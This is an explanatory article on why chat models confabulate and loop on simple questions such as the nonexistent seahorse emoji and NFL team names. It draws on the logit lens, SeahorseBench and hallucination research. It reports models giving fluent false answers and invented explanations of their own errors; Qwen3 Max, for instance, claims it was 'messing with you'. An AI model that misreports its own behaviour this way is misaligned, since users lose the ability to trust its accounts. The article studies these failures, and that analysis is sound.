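# Confabulation and looping in language models on simple factual and perceptual questions

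## What confabulation and looping are, and how a chat model produces an answer

Chat models are programs such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini that answer questions in ordinary language. They can write software and pass professional exams, but they sometimes fail on questions most people find easy. Some of these failures are confabulations, in which the model fluently gives a false answer and often defends it. Others are loops, in which the reply keeps returning to the same points.

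The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, gives an example of confabulation adapted from real AI responses. A riddle describes something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. The right answer is a coffee bean, but the model answered that it is a sugar cube and justified this line by line. It said that sugar is white but looks dark once it is in coffee, that people keep it on a high shelf and then crush it into the drink, and that it is dry until someone drops it into the tea. The reply ended by calling the riddle a clever play on words.

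### Four kinds of failure

*Confabulation* is a false answer that a model gives fluently and without awareness of having invented it. The answer can be an invented fact or an invented explanation of the model's own behaviour, such as a description of a method it did not use.

*Hallucination* is a more common and broader term than *confabulation*. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements generated by language models". This definition covers confabulations, but also other errors, such as a popular misconception that a model learned from its training text.

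A *self-correction loop* is a reply in which the model repeatedly gives a wrong answer, withdraws it and gives another. Chat models have done this when users asked for the seahorse emoji, which does not exist. A *repetition loop* is output, not necessarily false, that repeats the same words or statements until something stops it, usually a length limit.

### Where "confabulation" comes from, and the quarrel over the words

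*Stranger than Fiction* (Bortolotti, 2017) traces the word "confabulation" to the Latin *fabula*, a story. It is primarily a medical term. Korsakoff described the symptom in patients with amnesia, according to the review *Substance abuse and susceptibility to false memory formation*, and in 1901 Bonhoeffer distinguished a spontaneous, dream-like form from a "confabulation of embarrassment", in which the patient invents something to cover a memory gap. Later writers called this second form "provoked", because questions bring it on. It is closer to what chat models do, since a chat model normally writes in reply to a prompt.

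Bortolotti's example is a man named Henry, who has memory impairments from damage to the frontal part of the brain. Henry reports correctly that he is married and has four children. Asked how long he has been married, he says four months; the true figure is 30 years. Asked how he can have four children after four months, he says that they are adopted, which they are not. Clinicians call the first error primary confabulation and the second, which Henry produces to defend the first, secondary confabulation. He has no intention to deceive anyone. He fills the gap with whatever is plausible given the things he does know. (Bortolotti also applies the word to healthy people who give ill-founded reasons for their own choices.)

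The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists confabulation among twelve risks in the generative AI volume of its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), and defines it as "confidently stated but erroneous or false content". NIST includes replies that contradict what the model wrote earlier in the same conversation, and it warns of invented logic or citations that appear to justify an answer. The three supporting reasons in the sugar cube example are a small case of such invented logic.

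Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, prefer "confabulation" to "hallucination" because a hallucination is a perception without a stimulus, and a language model that misstates a fact is not perceiving anything. They grant that "confabulation" is less familiar and less evocative. *Confabulation* (2024) adds that the term is kinder to people with mental illness, though it finds that researchers often use the two words interchangeably. de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026), in *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, accept "confabulation" for text models but keep "hallucination" for speech-recognition software, which takes in a signal and sometimes transcribes words that nobody spoke. They say language models resemble patients only in their visible behaviour. Unlike Henry, who has lost memories of his own life, a language model has no life to remember.

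Other writers reject both words. In *ChatGPT is bullshit*, Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024) borrow a term from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, for whom a bullshitter, unlike a liar trying to hide the truth, does not care what is true. They argue that a chatbot is indifferent to truth in this sense because it estimates which word is likely to come next. But the label then applies to every output, so it does not distinguish errors from correct answers. *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, a popular version of the argument in Scientific American, describes the model as bullshitting even when what it says is true. The claim that models are indifferent to truth also fits less well now that developers reward them during training for answers that a program can check as correct.

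Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes*, go further and reject all three metaphors. They object that clinicians disagree on what "confabulation" means, and that its clearest sense, a false memory of one's own past, applies only to something that has a past. They ask what anyone would lose by giup mental metaphors for these errors. This is a sound warning against treating the metaphor as an explanation, but calling every error a "mistake" would lose a useful distinction. De Boer and colleagues point out that a model which repeats an error from its training text is merely misinformed, whereas a confabulating model produces something that was not in any source.

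Two technical papers give "confabulation" nearly opposite meanings. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* uses the word only for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed, the number that starts a program's random choices. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model given identical instructions sometimes names the right variant of a protein and sometimes a wrong one. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses the word only for errors that persist whatever one changes when using the model. Rates of "confabulation" from the two papers therefore cannot be compared. NIST's broader definition covers both kinds of error.

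### How a chat model writes a reply

The software first splits the text of the conversation into *tokens*, the units a model reads and writes, often a word or part of a word, and turns each into numbers. A neural network transforms these numbers through many layers that combine information across tokens. The final *output layer* scores every token in the vocabulary, often 100,000 or more. The program converts the scores into probabilities, draws one token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again. It repeats this until it draws a token that marks the end of the reply or the reply reaches a length limit.

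*Temperature* is the setting that controls how random the draw is. To turn the scores into probabilities, the program divides each score by the temperature, raises the number *e* to the result, and divides that by the sum of these powers over the whole vocabulary. Suppose a reply to the riddle so far reads "The answer is a", and only three continuations matter: "coffee" with a score of 2, "sugar" with 1 and "shadow" with 0. At temperature 1, their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. At temperature 0.5 they are about 87%, 12% and 2%, and at temperature 2 they are about 51%, 31% and 19%.

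So a model can score the right word highest and still write a wrong one, which in this example happens about one time in three at temperature 1. Lowering the temperature makes this error rarer, but a model that scores "sugar" highest will give that wrong answer more consistently.

Once a token is drawn, the program has no step that deletes it. After "sugar" is drawn, the network computes every later score from a text in which the answer is already "sugar". The model may go on to write "no, that is wrong", but this only adds tokens, and the wrong word stays in the input. In the riddle exchange, the model gave its answer before its three reasons, so the written reasons could not have influenced the answer. A justification written after an answer fits it because the model generates the justification from text that already contains the answer.

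In *reasoning mode*, the model writes out intermediate steps, its "chain of thought", before it gives the answer, so the steps are part of the input when it produces the answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* shows a reasoning model working on the same riddle. The model considers a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and chooses the coffee bean because of the words "morning light". The steps don't prove the answer, and one of them makes little sense. The model writes that the pencil and the candle fit well *because* being up high or being drowned is not central to either. It still gets the right answer. The report also mentions failures particular to reasoning models, including irrelevant, unproductive and repetitive chains of thought.

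The scores come from training, which has two main stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. OpenAI points out that the statements in this text aren't labeled true or false; the model is given only examples of fluent language and learns to produce more like them. In *post-training*, developers turn this model into an assistant using example answers, human ratings, and rewards for correct solutions to problems in areas such as mathematics and programming.

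NIST calls confabulation "a natural result" of designing models to predict the next token, since the same process produces both true and false sentences. OpenAI agrees about the origin but says hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can decline to answer when it is uncertain. These positions are compatible, because next-token prediction explains why a model can produce a false sentence as fluently as a true one but doesn't determine how often a well-trained model produces one.

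Two more things shape a reply without the user seeing them. The *system prompt* is a set of instructions from the developer that the model reads before the user's message; it may set a tone, forbid topics or supply facts. The *knowledge cutoff* is the date after which the model's training text contains little or nothing. To answer a question about later events, the model has to rely on information in the conversation, such as the system prompt or web search results, or extrapolate from older text. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* gives the cutoff as a particularly clear example of information missing from training.

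### Why trivial questions are informative

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the abilities of current systems "jagged" because the systems do very well on some hard tests and fail at some basic tasks. In July 2025, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score. Failing an easy question does not prove that a model's apparent ability on hard ones is fake, though someone who can follow only the easy questions might think so. These failures are informative for narrower reasons.

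Nobody disputes the right answer to a simple question such as how many legs a dog has. When a model gets a point of law or pharmacology wrong, a critic has to establish the truth first, and the model's defenders can blame an ambiguous question or a disputed source. The questioner can also see a simple error at once, without trusting an expert or another program. Most readers could not tell whether a model had named the right protein variant as the target of the drug sotorasib, so a fluent wrong answer would pass. When a model defends a plainly wrong answer just as fluently, it shows how little the tone of a reply reveals about its truth. NIST worries about cases where the reader cannot tell, such as when an invented detail in a summary of a patient's records leads a doctor to the wrong diagnosis.

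Some questions only look easy, however. People readily answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although it was Noah who built the Ark. De Boer and colleagues report that language models may make the same mistake. A model's failure on such a question is weak evidence that it differs from a person, so it is worth checking that people answer an "easy" question correctly before drawing conclusions from it.

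### Screenshots, settings and dates

Most of these failures first became known through screenshots on social media, which are weak evidence of how often a failure happens because people post the absurd replies and not the correct ones. If a model fails on a question 2% of the time and 100,000 people ask it, about 2,000 of them will get a wrong answer, and anyone who sees only their posts will think the model always fails. A sceptic who tries the question once and gets a correct reply has shown only that the model does not always fail. Because the program draws tokens at random, measuring a failure rate requires running the same question many times.

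A screenshot can also leave out much of what produced the reply. Earlier messages in a conversation are part of the input, as Pantsar and Fabry note, so a user can steer a model into an error and then crop those messages out. The system prompt isn't visible either. The product name may not identify which model answered, because the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes ChatGPT as a combination of several models of different sizes with web access and other components, and developers keep updating their products after release. A claim that "ChatGPT cannot do this" is therefore incomplete without the model's name, the date, and the reasoning mode and web search settings.

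## The seahorse emoji that does not exist

In early September 2025, people on social media found that asking ChatGPT whether there is a seahorse emoji could send it into a self-correction loop. It would say yes, write a different animal's emoji, retract it and try again, sometimes at great length. SeahorseBench's *Seahorse Benchmark*, a small test that a developer built that week, traces the craze to a post on X dated 6 September.

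Unicode, the standard list of characters for computers, has no seahorse emoji. Emojis are characters, like letters and commas. The Unicode Consortium, which maintains the list, gives each character a number called a code point, and a phone that receives the number draws the picture. The list includes a tropical fish, an octopus, a seal, a horse and a unicorn. The consortium turned down a proposal for a seahorse in 2018.

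Tangermann, in *ChatGPT Goes Completely Haywire*, collected several replies. In one, ChatGPT (running GPT-5) said the emoji exists, then listed ten sea creatures and a horse. It next gave a unicorn as the official seahorse emoji, retracted that and offered a dragon. Another reply gave a "FINAL ACTUAL TRUE ANSWER", which was a unicorn followed by the words "stop brain". Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 offered a unicorn and a wave, withdrew both, and then attributed the errors to its unreliable display of emojis, while stating that the seahorse was definitely in the standard set. Bortolotti's patient Henry similarly invented an adoption to save his answer about his marriage.

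Tangermann attributes the behaviour to the models' eagerness to please. That explanation fits poorly, because the question doesn't imply a preferred answer and a page of wrong animal emoji wouldn't please users.

### Why models answer "yes"

*Why do LLMs freak out over the seahorse emoji?* (2025) is by Theia Vogel, an AI researcher who maintains an open-source tool for steering language models. Vogel repeatedly asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B whether a seahorse emoji exists, and allowed only a one-word yes or no. All three answered yes. The error is therefore present before any loop begins, since the models had not yet produced a wrong emoji to correct.

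Vogel offers two possible sources for it. Many people remember a seahorse emoji, and their posts are in the text that models learn from. Such shared false memories go by the name "Mandela effect", after the common but mistaken memory that Nelson Mandela died in prison in the 1980s. The other possibility is what Vogel calls a "convergent belief". Unicode has so many aquatic animals that people and models could each reasonably guess that the seahorse is among them. (*LLMs and the seahorse emoji*, which reprints this passage, calls the question the 2025 version of asking how many r's a word contains.)

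By de Boer and colleagues' definitions, a model is misinformed if it learned the error from people who misremember, and confabulating if it guessed from the existence of dolphin and squid emoji. The model answers "yes" in both cases, so we can't distinguish them from the seahorse question alone. It would help to ask about equally plausible animals that have no emoji and for which few people claim to remember one.

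The false answer can appear in the same response as correct information. One user asked ChatGPT why language models think there is a seahorse emoji and got a sensible explanation, including the point about human memories. ChatGPT then added as a "fun fact" that Unicode does have a seahorse emoji, and went into the usual loop.

### The logit lens

A false "yes" explains the opening of the reply but not the string of animals after it. Vogel looked for the source of the animals with the *logit lens*, a technique for inspecting a network's calculation before it is finished.

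At each position in the text, a language model keeps a long list of numbers called the *hidden state*. Each layer uses this list to compute an update, then adds the update to the list. Normally only the list from the last layer goes to the output layer, which turns it into a score, or "logit", for each token. But the list has the same length at every layer, so a researcher can pass the list from an earlier layer straight to the output layer and see which token scores highest. This is the token the model would favour if its remaining layers were missing. Repeating this at many depths gives a rough record of how a prediction forms.

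The blogger nostalgebraist described the method in *interpreting GPT* (2020), using GPT-2, and later tried it on other models with up to 2.7 billion parameters. A known weakness is that the output layer was trained to decode finished states, so it may decode an early layer incorrectly if that layer holds information in a different form. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues found the method useful but often brittle in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023). Their "tuned lens" adds a small trained translation step for each layer without changing the model.

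Anthropic's newer "J-lens" is meant to correct the same misreading of early layers, but it does not always do better than the plain logit lens. In *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* (2026), the logit lens beat it on all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and on 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. These models are tiny by current standards, so the result is weak evidence about Llama 3.3 70B.

### From "seahorse plus emoji" to a fish

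Vogel looked at the point where Llama has written that there is a seahorse emoji, followed by a colon, and has to write the emoji itself. In the late layers, the lens gave tokens related to both the animal and an emoji. Vogel reads this as a hidden state that means roughly "seahorse plus emoji". The state itself is fine, since it describes what the sentence calls for.

The error arises at the output layer, which stores one list of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. To score a token, the layer multiplies the token's list by the hidden state, number by number, and adds up the results (a dot product). A token scores high when its list resembles the state. *Is there a seahorse emoji?*, which attributes a short version of the explanation to Brian Huang, likens the state to word2vec, an older method in which adding the vectors of two words can give the vector of a combined idea. For an emoji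 that exists, the combined vector is close to a real token's list. The seahorse emoji has no such list, so the highest score goes to a token whose list is similar to the combined vector.

A toy example with invented numbers shows the arithmetic. Each list has three numbers, standing for "sea", "horse" and "emoji". The hidden state is (1, 1, 2) after "there is a seahorse emoji:" and (0, 1, 2) after "there is a horse emoji:". The vocabulary has four tokens, and the program turns their scores into probabilities at temperature 1.

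| Token | Its list | Score and probability when the sentence calls for a seahorse | Score and probability when it calls for a horse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tropical fish emoji | (1, 0, 1) | 3, 37% | 2, 20% |
| Horse emoji | (0, 1, 1) | 3, 37% | 3, 53% |
| The word "seahorse" | (1, 1, 0) | 2, 13% | 1, 7% |
| Coffee emoji | (0, 0, 1) | 2, 13% | 2, 20% |

When the sentence calls for a horse, the horse emoji scores clearly higher than the others. In a real network, with thousands of numbers per list, its lead would usually be much larger. When the sentence calls for a seahorse, the fish and the horse tie, since each matches half of what the state describes. A seahorse emoji with the list (1, 1, 1) would score 4 and get about 50%. Without it, the fish and the horse get most of that share, because the probabilities have to add up to 100% even if no token fits, and the output layer cannot indicate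 that the best match is poor.

"No matching token" is a slight simplification, because many models write an emoji as two or more tokens, each standing for part of its code. Such a model first writes a token that many animal emoji share, then one that determines which animal it is. No token at that point completes a seahorse, so the outcome is the same.

The program adds the fish to the text, and the network computes its next scores from a sentence that presents a fish as the seahorse emoji. The network easily recognises a fish emoji, so the most likely continuation is a remark like "wait, that's a fish". The model can therefore detect the error only after writing the emoji. A person with the same false memory would look through the animals on the emoji keyboard and find no seahorse before sending anything.

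When a model is asked for a horse emoji, the same steps end after one round. The model's internal state represents "horse plus emoji", the output layer has a close match, and the model writes it, leaving nothing to correct. One user asked a Qwen model for the horse emoji and got it at once. When the user then asked for the seahorse, the model wrote parrot, horse and coral emojis before concluding that there is no seahorse emoji.

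Spicker (2026), in *The Model Has No Seahorse*, calls this mismatch a vocabulary gap, meaning that a model can represent things internally that its vocabulary cannot express. The gap causes the failure only when the model also wrongly answers that the emoji exists. There is no Kilimanjaro emoji either, and a network can presumably form a state for "Kilimanjaro plus emoji" just as easily, but a model that answers that no such emoji exists never has to write one.

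One reader of Vogel's post argued that a model never sees in pretraining what happens when it tries to write a seahorse emoji itself, because it learns from text that others wrote. Reinforcement learning, the part of post-training in which developers reward or penalise the model's own replies, can supply that experience. The argument is plausible, though GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had both been through post-training and still said the emoji exists.

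### Why some replies recover

SeahorseBench asked each model "Is there a seahorse emoji?" ten times and published some of the replies, which vary a good deal even within one model. In one run, the 10 September 2025 release of the Chinese model Kimi K2 gave a unicorn, a horse and an octopus, rejected each in turn, and correctly concluded that there is no official seahorse emoji. In another run, the same release settled on the horse and kept presenting it as the answer, under headings such as "Final truth", until the reply was cut off mid-sentence.

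The opening "yes" makes another attempt likely, because a writer who has said that an emoji exists and shown the wrong one would normally go on to show the right one. But the failed attempts are evidence that the emoji does not exist, so they make the model more likely to retract the "yes". Whether it tries again or retracts depends partly on the random sampling of tokens. Three published Kimi K2 replies, each from a different release, all begin with the unicorn and then the horse before diverging.

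Repetition can then keep the reply looping, because a phrase that has already appeared several times becomes more likely to appear again. Suppose that after each wrong emoji a model has a 30% chance of writing that no seahorse emoji exists. After ten failures, only about 3% of replies would still be looping. If repetition lowered the chance to 5%, about 60% would still be looping. These percentages are also invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real ones. Kimi K2's long reply includes the remark "this is getting repetitive", but the reply keeps repeating itself afterward.

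Reasoning mode lets a model work through this before it answers, but does not guarantee a correct answer. One user reported that GPT-5 in its reasoning mode took nearly two minutes and answered correctly. In a reply that SeahorseBench published, OpenAI's smaller gpt-oss-20b proposes the dolphin emoji dozens of times in its reasoning, notes that this is a dolphin, writes "I'm stuck" and "I'm going insane", and never reaches an answer.

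Other replies don't loop because the model doesn't detect its error. Qwen2.5 7B, the smallest model whose size is clear from its name, answered that there is a seahorse emoji, produced a long-necked dinosaur, and did not correct it. In one run, it added that the symbol is often used for "themes related to seahorses, the ocean, or marine life". In another run, gpt-oss-20b produced a seal and a table with a code point, a release year of 2020 and a description of how the seahorse looks on Apple, Google and Microsoft devices. The code point belongs to the hippopotamus. Looping is better for a reader who doesn't know the facts, because the repeated corrections at least show that something is wrong.

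A model that corrects itself can still make other false claims in the same reply. Qwen3 Max produced emojis of horses, seals, a tropical fish and an otter, falsely explained its errors by saying "I'm messing with you!", and finally answered "no". One Kimi K2 reply retracted the emoji it had given, claimed that a seahorse had been added in 2023 as a combination of other characters, and then repeated that there is no official seahorse emoji.

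### How far the evidence goes

The evidence for Vogel's explanation is stronger for some steps than for others. The false "yes" was measured directly in all three models. The output layer always produces some token, however poor the match, because of how these networks are built, and there is little reason to doubt that this holds for GPT-5. The evidence for the "seahorse plus emoji" state is less direct for ChatGPT, because the logit lens needs the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network. Meta has released Llama's weights, but OpenAI and Anthropic keep those of GPT-5 and Claude private. For ChatGPT, this central step is therefore inferred from similar behaviour in Llama.

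Someone could narrow this gap fairly easily by applying the lens to gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI has released. SeahorseBench recorded that model looping over the dolphin emoji. If the lens showed the same pattern there, the evidence would at least come from a model made by the company behind ChatGPT.

Even for Llama, the logit lens shows only a correlation. Vogel saw tokens for the animal and for an emoji in the late layers, and then saw the wrong emoji come out. This does not prove that one caused the other. A 2026 course at Northeastern University uses logit lens readings to teach this caution. Its students have to list rival explanations for an observation, such as an artefact of the way text is split into tokens, and design an experiment to tell them apart.

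Know Your Meme's *Asking AI if There's a Seahorse Emoji* reports a rival explanation from a user named van der Meulen, in which the model splits "seahorse" into "sea" and "horse", and "sea" leads it to the tropical fish. The model then keeps repeating a pattern that is common in training text, a statement followed by a correction. The part about corrections is compatible with Vogel's account and may well be right. The problem with the part about splitting is that, if a split word were enough to derail a model, "jellyfish" should often go wrong too wherever the tokenizer cuts it into "jelly" and "fish", even though Unicode has a jellyfish emoji. On Vogel's account, the model should produce that emoji correctly. It would be easy to test this, and also to ask about an animal whose name is a single token but which has no emoji.

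A more decisive test would change the hidden state and see how the output changes. Researchers could remove the "sea" component from Llama's state just before it writes the emoji. If Vogel is right, Llama should then rarely write the fish and often write the horse. They could also add a new token to the vocabulary, with numbers that match the "seahorse plus emoji" state, without changing the rest of the network. The explanation predicts that Llama would write this token at the first attempt, and that the loop would disappear if the network could also recognise the token when reading it. A success would confirm the explanation for Llama but not for other models, since interventions of this type often work on one family of models and fail on another.

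### What SeahorseBench measured

SeahorseBench is the only one of these sources that tries to quantify the failure. Its 11 September 2025 release sent the question to six models ten times each, for 60 replies. A judge model then answered yes-or-no questions about each reply, in 300 calls total. These included whether the reply at first suggested that the emoji exists, insisted more than once, concluded that there is none, or told users to look for it themselves. The program used the judge's answers to compute a "delusion score", where higher is worse.

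The scores moved around a great deal in three days.

| Release (UTC) | Models | Average delusion score |
|---|---|---|
| 8 September, 23:02 | Kimi K2, Qwen3 Max, Sonoma Sky Alpha | 0 |
| 10 September, 03:34 | Kimi K2, Qwen3 Max, Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral Small 3.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, Grok Code Fast 1 | 121.33 |
| 10 September, 04:14 | The same six | 124.5 |
| 10 September, 05:14 | gpt-oss-20b in place of Grok Code Fast 1 | 126.83 |
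| 11 September, 02:33 | The same six as at 05:14 | 154.33 |
| 11 September, 03:58 | The same six | 123.67 |

A score above 100 cannot be a percentage. The developer, lachlanglasgow, published notes with the code for *Seahorse Benchmark*, but they give no formula for the score. The zero in the first release is hard to believe, since it covers two models that produced long loops little more than a day later. The site also displays a "success rate" of 95% or more next to the score, but this evidently doesn't count correct answers, because so many of the published replies are wrong.

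The judge's questions were part of the problem. In SeahorseBench, until the last release, the judge had to say whether the reply suggests "that a seahorse does in fact exist". Seahorses do exist, so a judge could answer yes about a correct reply. The developer changed "seahorse" to "seahorse emoji" and reworded other questions, and the average fell by about 31 points in 85 minutes. Chance may account for a good part of the drop, because the average had risen by almost as much between the two releases before that, with the same models and essentially the same questions.

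The program's handling of the judge's replies adds more noise. When a judge returned a question in slightly different words, the program tried to match it to the original, and if that failed, it recorded the new wording as a separate question. That is probably why one release lists two almost identical versions of the question about users finding the emoji themselves. When a reply was even messier, the program collected every "yes" and "no" in it and assigned them to the questions in order.

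Ten runs per model would give only a rough estimate of its failure rate, even with a flawless judge. A model that fails half the time will fail three times or fewer in about one in six batches of ten runs. The replies are more useful than the scores because they show that models differed from the start. In SeahorseBench, Grok Code Fast 1 answered "no" straight away on 10 September, while Mistral Small called the unicorn a seahorse and took it back in the same sentence.

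### How newer models answer

In late November 2025, Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models independently, gave a range of models the prompt "Show me a seahorse emoji". Several correctly declined, but one produced perhaps the most elaborate loop on record. It claimed to consult Poseidon, reported an "infinite loop error", gave the code point for the beaver emoji and listed map coordinates in Arizona as the seahorse emoji's location.

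In 2026 the AI vendor Opper ran the question through polls that recorded several models' answers and explanations. In the poll *Is there a seahorse emoji and if so show it*, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.20, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4 answered no. Only Mistral Large answered yes, and it offered a shark, an octopus and a blowfish while describing each as incorrect. In another Opper poll, Grok 4.20 instead answered yes and gave an invented code and a 2017 release date. Opper also recorded a poll in which GPT-5 answered yes while Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.5 answered no.

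Newer models are not always more accurate, either. Claude Opus 4 voted no in two of these polls, while the later Claude Opus 4.5 voted yes in a third, where all six models were wrong. Opper shows that Claude Opus 4.5 presented a squid as the seahorse, noticed the mistake and wrote that it did not believe the emoji existed. Its vote stayed at yes, as one would expect if it had committed to an answer before checking it.

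These results are from one run per model, on a vendor's website, and developers have since replaced most of the models. Still, the leading models of early 2026 mostly got the question right, and long loops had become unusual among them.

It is less clear that the underlying weakness has gone, because the seahorse became famous. Models trained after September 2025 may have been trained on dozens of articles saying that the emoji doesn't exist, and models with web search can look it up. Google's AI Mode, which draws on search results, answered Tangermann correctly in 2025 and mentioned the Mandela effect. Perplexity's Sonar Pro, which also searches the web, did the same in Opper's 2026 poll, citing Emojipedia and online discussions of the meme. A model can learn the right answer about seahorses this way and still try to write some other emoji that doesn't exist. Testing for that would require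 a list of plausible missing emojis that have never been in the news.

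## The football team whose name does not end in "s", and other spelling questions

Later in September 2025, ChatGPT users found a second question that set off self-correction loops: is there an NFL team whose name doesn't end in "s"? The answer is no, because the names of all 32 teams in the NFL, the American professional football league, end in "s". A model can write all of these names, whereas the seahorse question asks for something missing from its vocabulary.

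Landymore's *ChatGPT Has a Stroke When You Ask It This Specific Question* reports an example that spread on Reddit. Asked about a football team whose name does not end in "s", ChatGPT answered that there are two, the Miami Dolphins and the Green Bay Packers, and marked both as ending in "s". It continued like this for several paragraphs, at one point introducing "the correct answer (for real this time)", but never gave a correct answer. Other users received replies that reached the correct answer after similar mistakes. Landymore's outlet, Futurism, got similar results when it tried the question.

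### One reply, line by line

*ChatGPT* (Mariani, 2025), posted on 25 September to a discussion group for a programming language, reproduces a complete reply. The reply first restates the question and correctly notes that most NFL names end in "s" because they are plurals. It goes wrong with the next words, "But there are exceptions", which introduce a list. In the Reddit example, the first word of the reply, "Yes", has the same effect.

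A list of exceptions has to contain names, so the model writes one, the Miami Dolphins. Once the name is in the text that the network reads, the model correctly adds that it "ends with s". It does the same for the Tampa Bay Buccaneers. Then it writes "The exceptions are", lists the Bills and the Packers, and marks both as ending in "s" too.

The model then writes "Wait, let me carefully scan the full list". It starts with the result, in the heading "NFL Teams not ending with 's'", whereas a real scan would go through the teams first. It lists the Commanders, Jets, Patriots, Raiders and Bears under that heading, then adds another heading and four more teams.

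The model then produces two names that don't end in "s", the Miami Heat and the Utah Jazz, and correctly labels both as basketball teams. Each fits half of the description, as the fish and the horse do in the seahorse loop.

The reply twice gives the correct answer, which is that no current team is an exception. Under "exactly two exceptions" it lists the Washington Football Team, an old name of the Commanders, and then "None currently". A later list ends with "NONE". Both times, the next lines introduce a new list of exceptions. In total, the reply announces exceptions a dozen times and proposes 17 of the 32 current teams, including the Dolphins five times. A table of all 32 teams would have settled the question at the start, but the reply only offers to make one at the end.

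Each time the model writes a name in this reply, such as "Dolphins", it then correctly identifies whether the name ends in "s". The claim that comes before the names is false, and each new heading repeats it.

### Answering before checking

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) had studied questions of this form two years earlier in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*. One of their sets has 500 questions asking whether any US senator ever represented a given state and attended a given college, all chosen so that the answer is no. Two other sets contain questions about whether a number is prime and whether a series of flights connects two cities.

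Across the three sets, GPT-4 began its reply with "Yes" or "No" 95.67% of the time, and the ChatGPT model of that period did so 98.40% of the time. The network therefore had to determine the answer while computing a single token, before the text contained any senator's name. GPT-4 answered correctly 16.6% of the time and ChatGPT 39.87%, and they supported their wrong answers with invented facts. For example, GPT-4 answered that a New Hampshire senator had attended the University of Pennsylvania, and named John P. Hale. When Zhang and colleagues asked about Hale in a new conversation, GPT-4 correctly answered that he went to Bowdoin. When asked about their own false claims in new conversations, GPT-4 identified 87% of them as false and ChatGPT 67%.

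So the models often had the fact they needed and gave the wrong answer anyway. When Zhang and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to the prompt, so that the models reasoned before answering, the models answered all the senator questions correctly, and errors fell to 10% or less on the prime numbers and 30% or less on the flights. Sampling at higher temperatures made little difference. The improvement from step-by-step prompting is good evidence that early commitment was a cause of the errors, because the model was the same in both conditions and only the point at which it gave its answer changed.

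*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) examines a text-diffusion model from Google DeepMind, which starts with a block of random tokens and repeatedly revises the whole block, so later words can change earlier ones. The researchers asked the model how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800 and told it to state its answer before its reasoning. After four rounds of revision, its leading answer was 9. Over the next three rounds, it filled in the reasoning below, and the answer at the top changed to 8, which is correct (the squares of 21 to 28). An ordinary chat model could only have added a correction underneath. However, the diffusion model sometimes kept an early wrong answer too.

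### Where the retractions come from

Early commitment doesn't explain why ChatGPT kept taking its answers back. The 2023 models mostly defended the senators they had invented, and Zhang and colleagues saw GPT-4 admit a mistake and revise its answer in only a few cases. They proposed training models on text that gives a wrong solution, then "Sorry, that was incorrect", then the right solution.

Developers have since trained reasoning models on large amounts of text containing such corrections. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, counted words such as "wait", "hold on" and "but" in public training sets. In five ordinary chat sets, the median example contained none. In two large sets written by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170. The median of zero is still striking, though the raw counts exaggerate the contrast because reasoning texts are much longer and "but" is a common word.

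Tsui also placed the same error, such as the statement that 1 + 1 is 3, either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply. Across 14 open models without a reasoning mode, the chance of reaching the right answer was on average 64.5% lower when the error was in the model's own reply. At that rate, a model that recovered from a user's error 80% of the time would recover from its own about 28% of the time. Adding "Wait" after the error closed 89.3% of this gap. Training on 5,306 examples of corrections closed 76%, which is direct evidence that training on such text makes models retract errors more often.

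The habit could also have other sources. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) found that ordinary chat models, including Llama 3.3 70B, also interrupt themselves with phrases like "Wait a minute, let me double-check that". OpenAI keeps ChatGPT's training text private, so outsiders can't count the retractions in it.

A retraction helps only if a better answer follows it. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026), named after the rhetorical figure in which speakers correct themselves, argues that "wait, let me reconsider" makes other lines of reasoning more likely even if no reconsidering takes place. It adds that models often correct themselves unreliably without concrete information, such as a tool's result or a retrieved fact. In Mariani's transcript, the model gets no new information after "Wait" and names another team as if its name did not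 end in "s".

Retractions and early commitment therefore explain different parts of the loop. A model that commits early and never learned to retract would probably answer "Yes, the Miami Dolphins" and stop, leaving the error uncorrected.

### What a model reads when it reads "strawberry"

Many people blamed the football loop on tokenisation, the splitting of text into tokens, because it was already the usual explanation for spelling errors. A person counting the r's in "strawberry" sees ten letters, but when Dataconomy (2025) entered the word into OpenAI's tokenizer tool, it came out as three tokens, "st", "raw" and "berry". The number that stands for "berry" doesn't indicate that the token contains two r's, so the network can only have learned this from its training text, for example from passages that spell words out.

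Models learn much of how their tokens are spelled. Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, asked four open models to spell single tokens of at least five letters. Llama 3 8B got 94.4% entirely right, and the weakest model, Amber, got 58.9%. Hiraoka and Inui then trained small classifiers to read letters from the models' internal numbers. In the three models with large vocabularies, the classifiers could identify a token's first letter more than 80% of the time from the list of numbers that first represents the token, but they identified later letters much less often. The network reconstructs those later letters in its later layers, while it is spelling.

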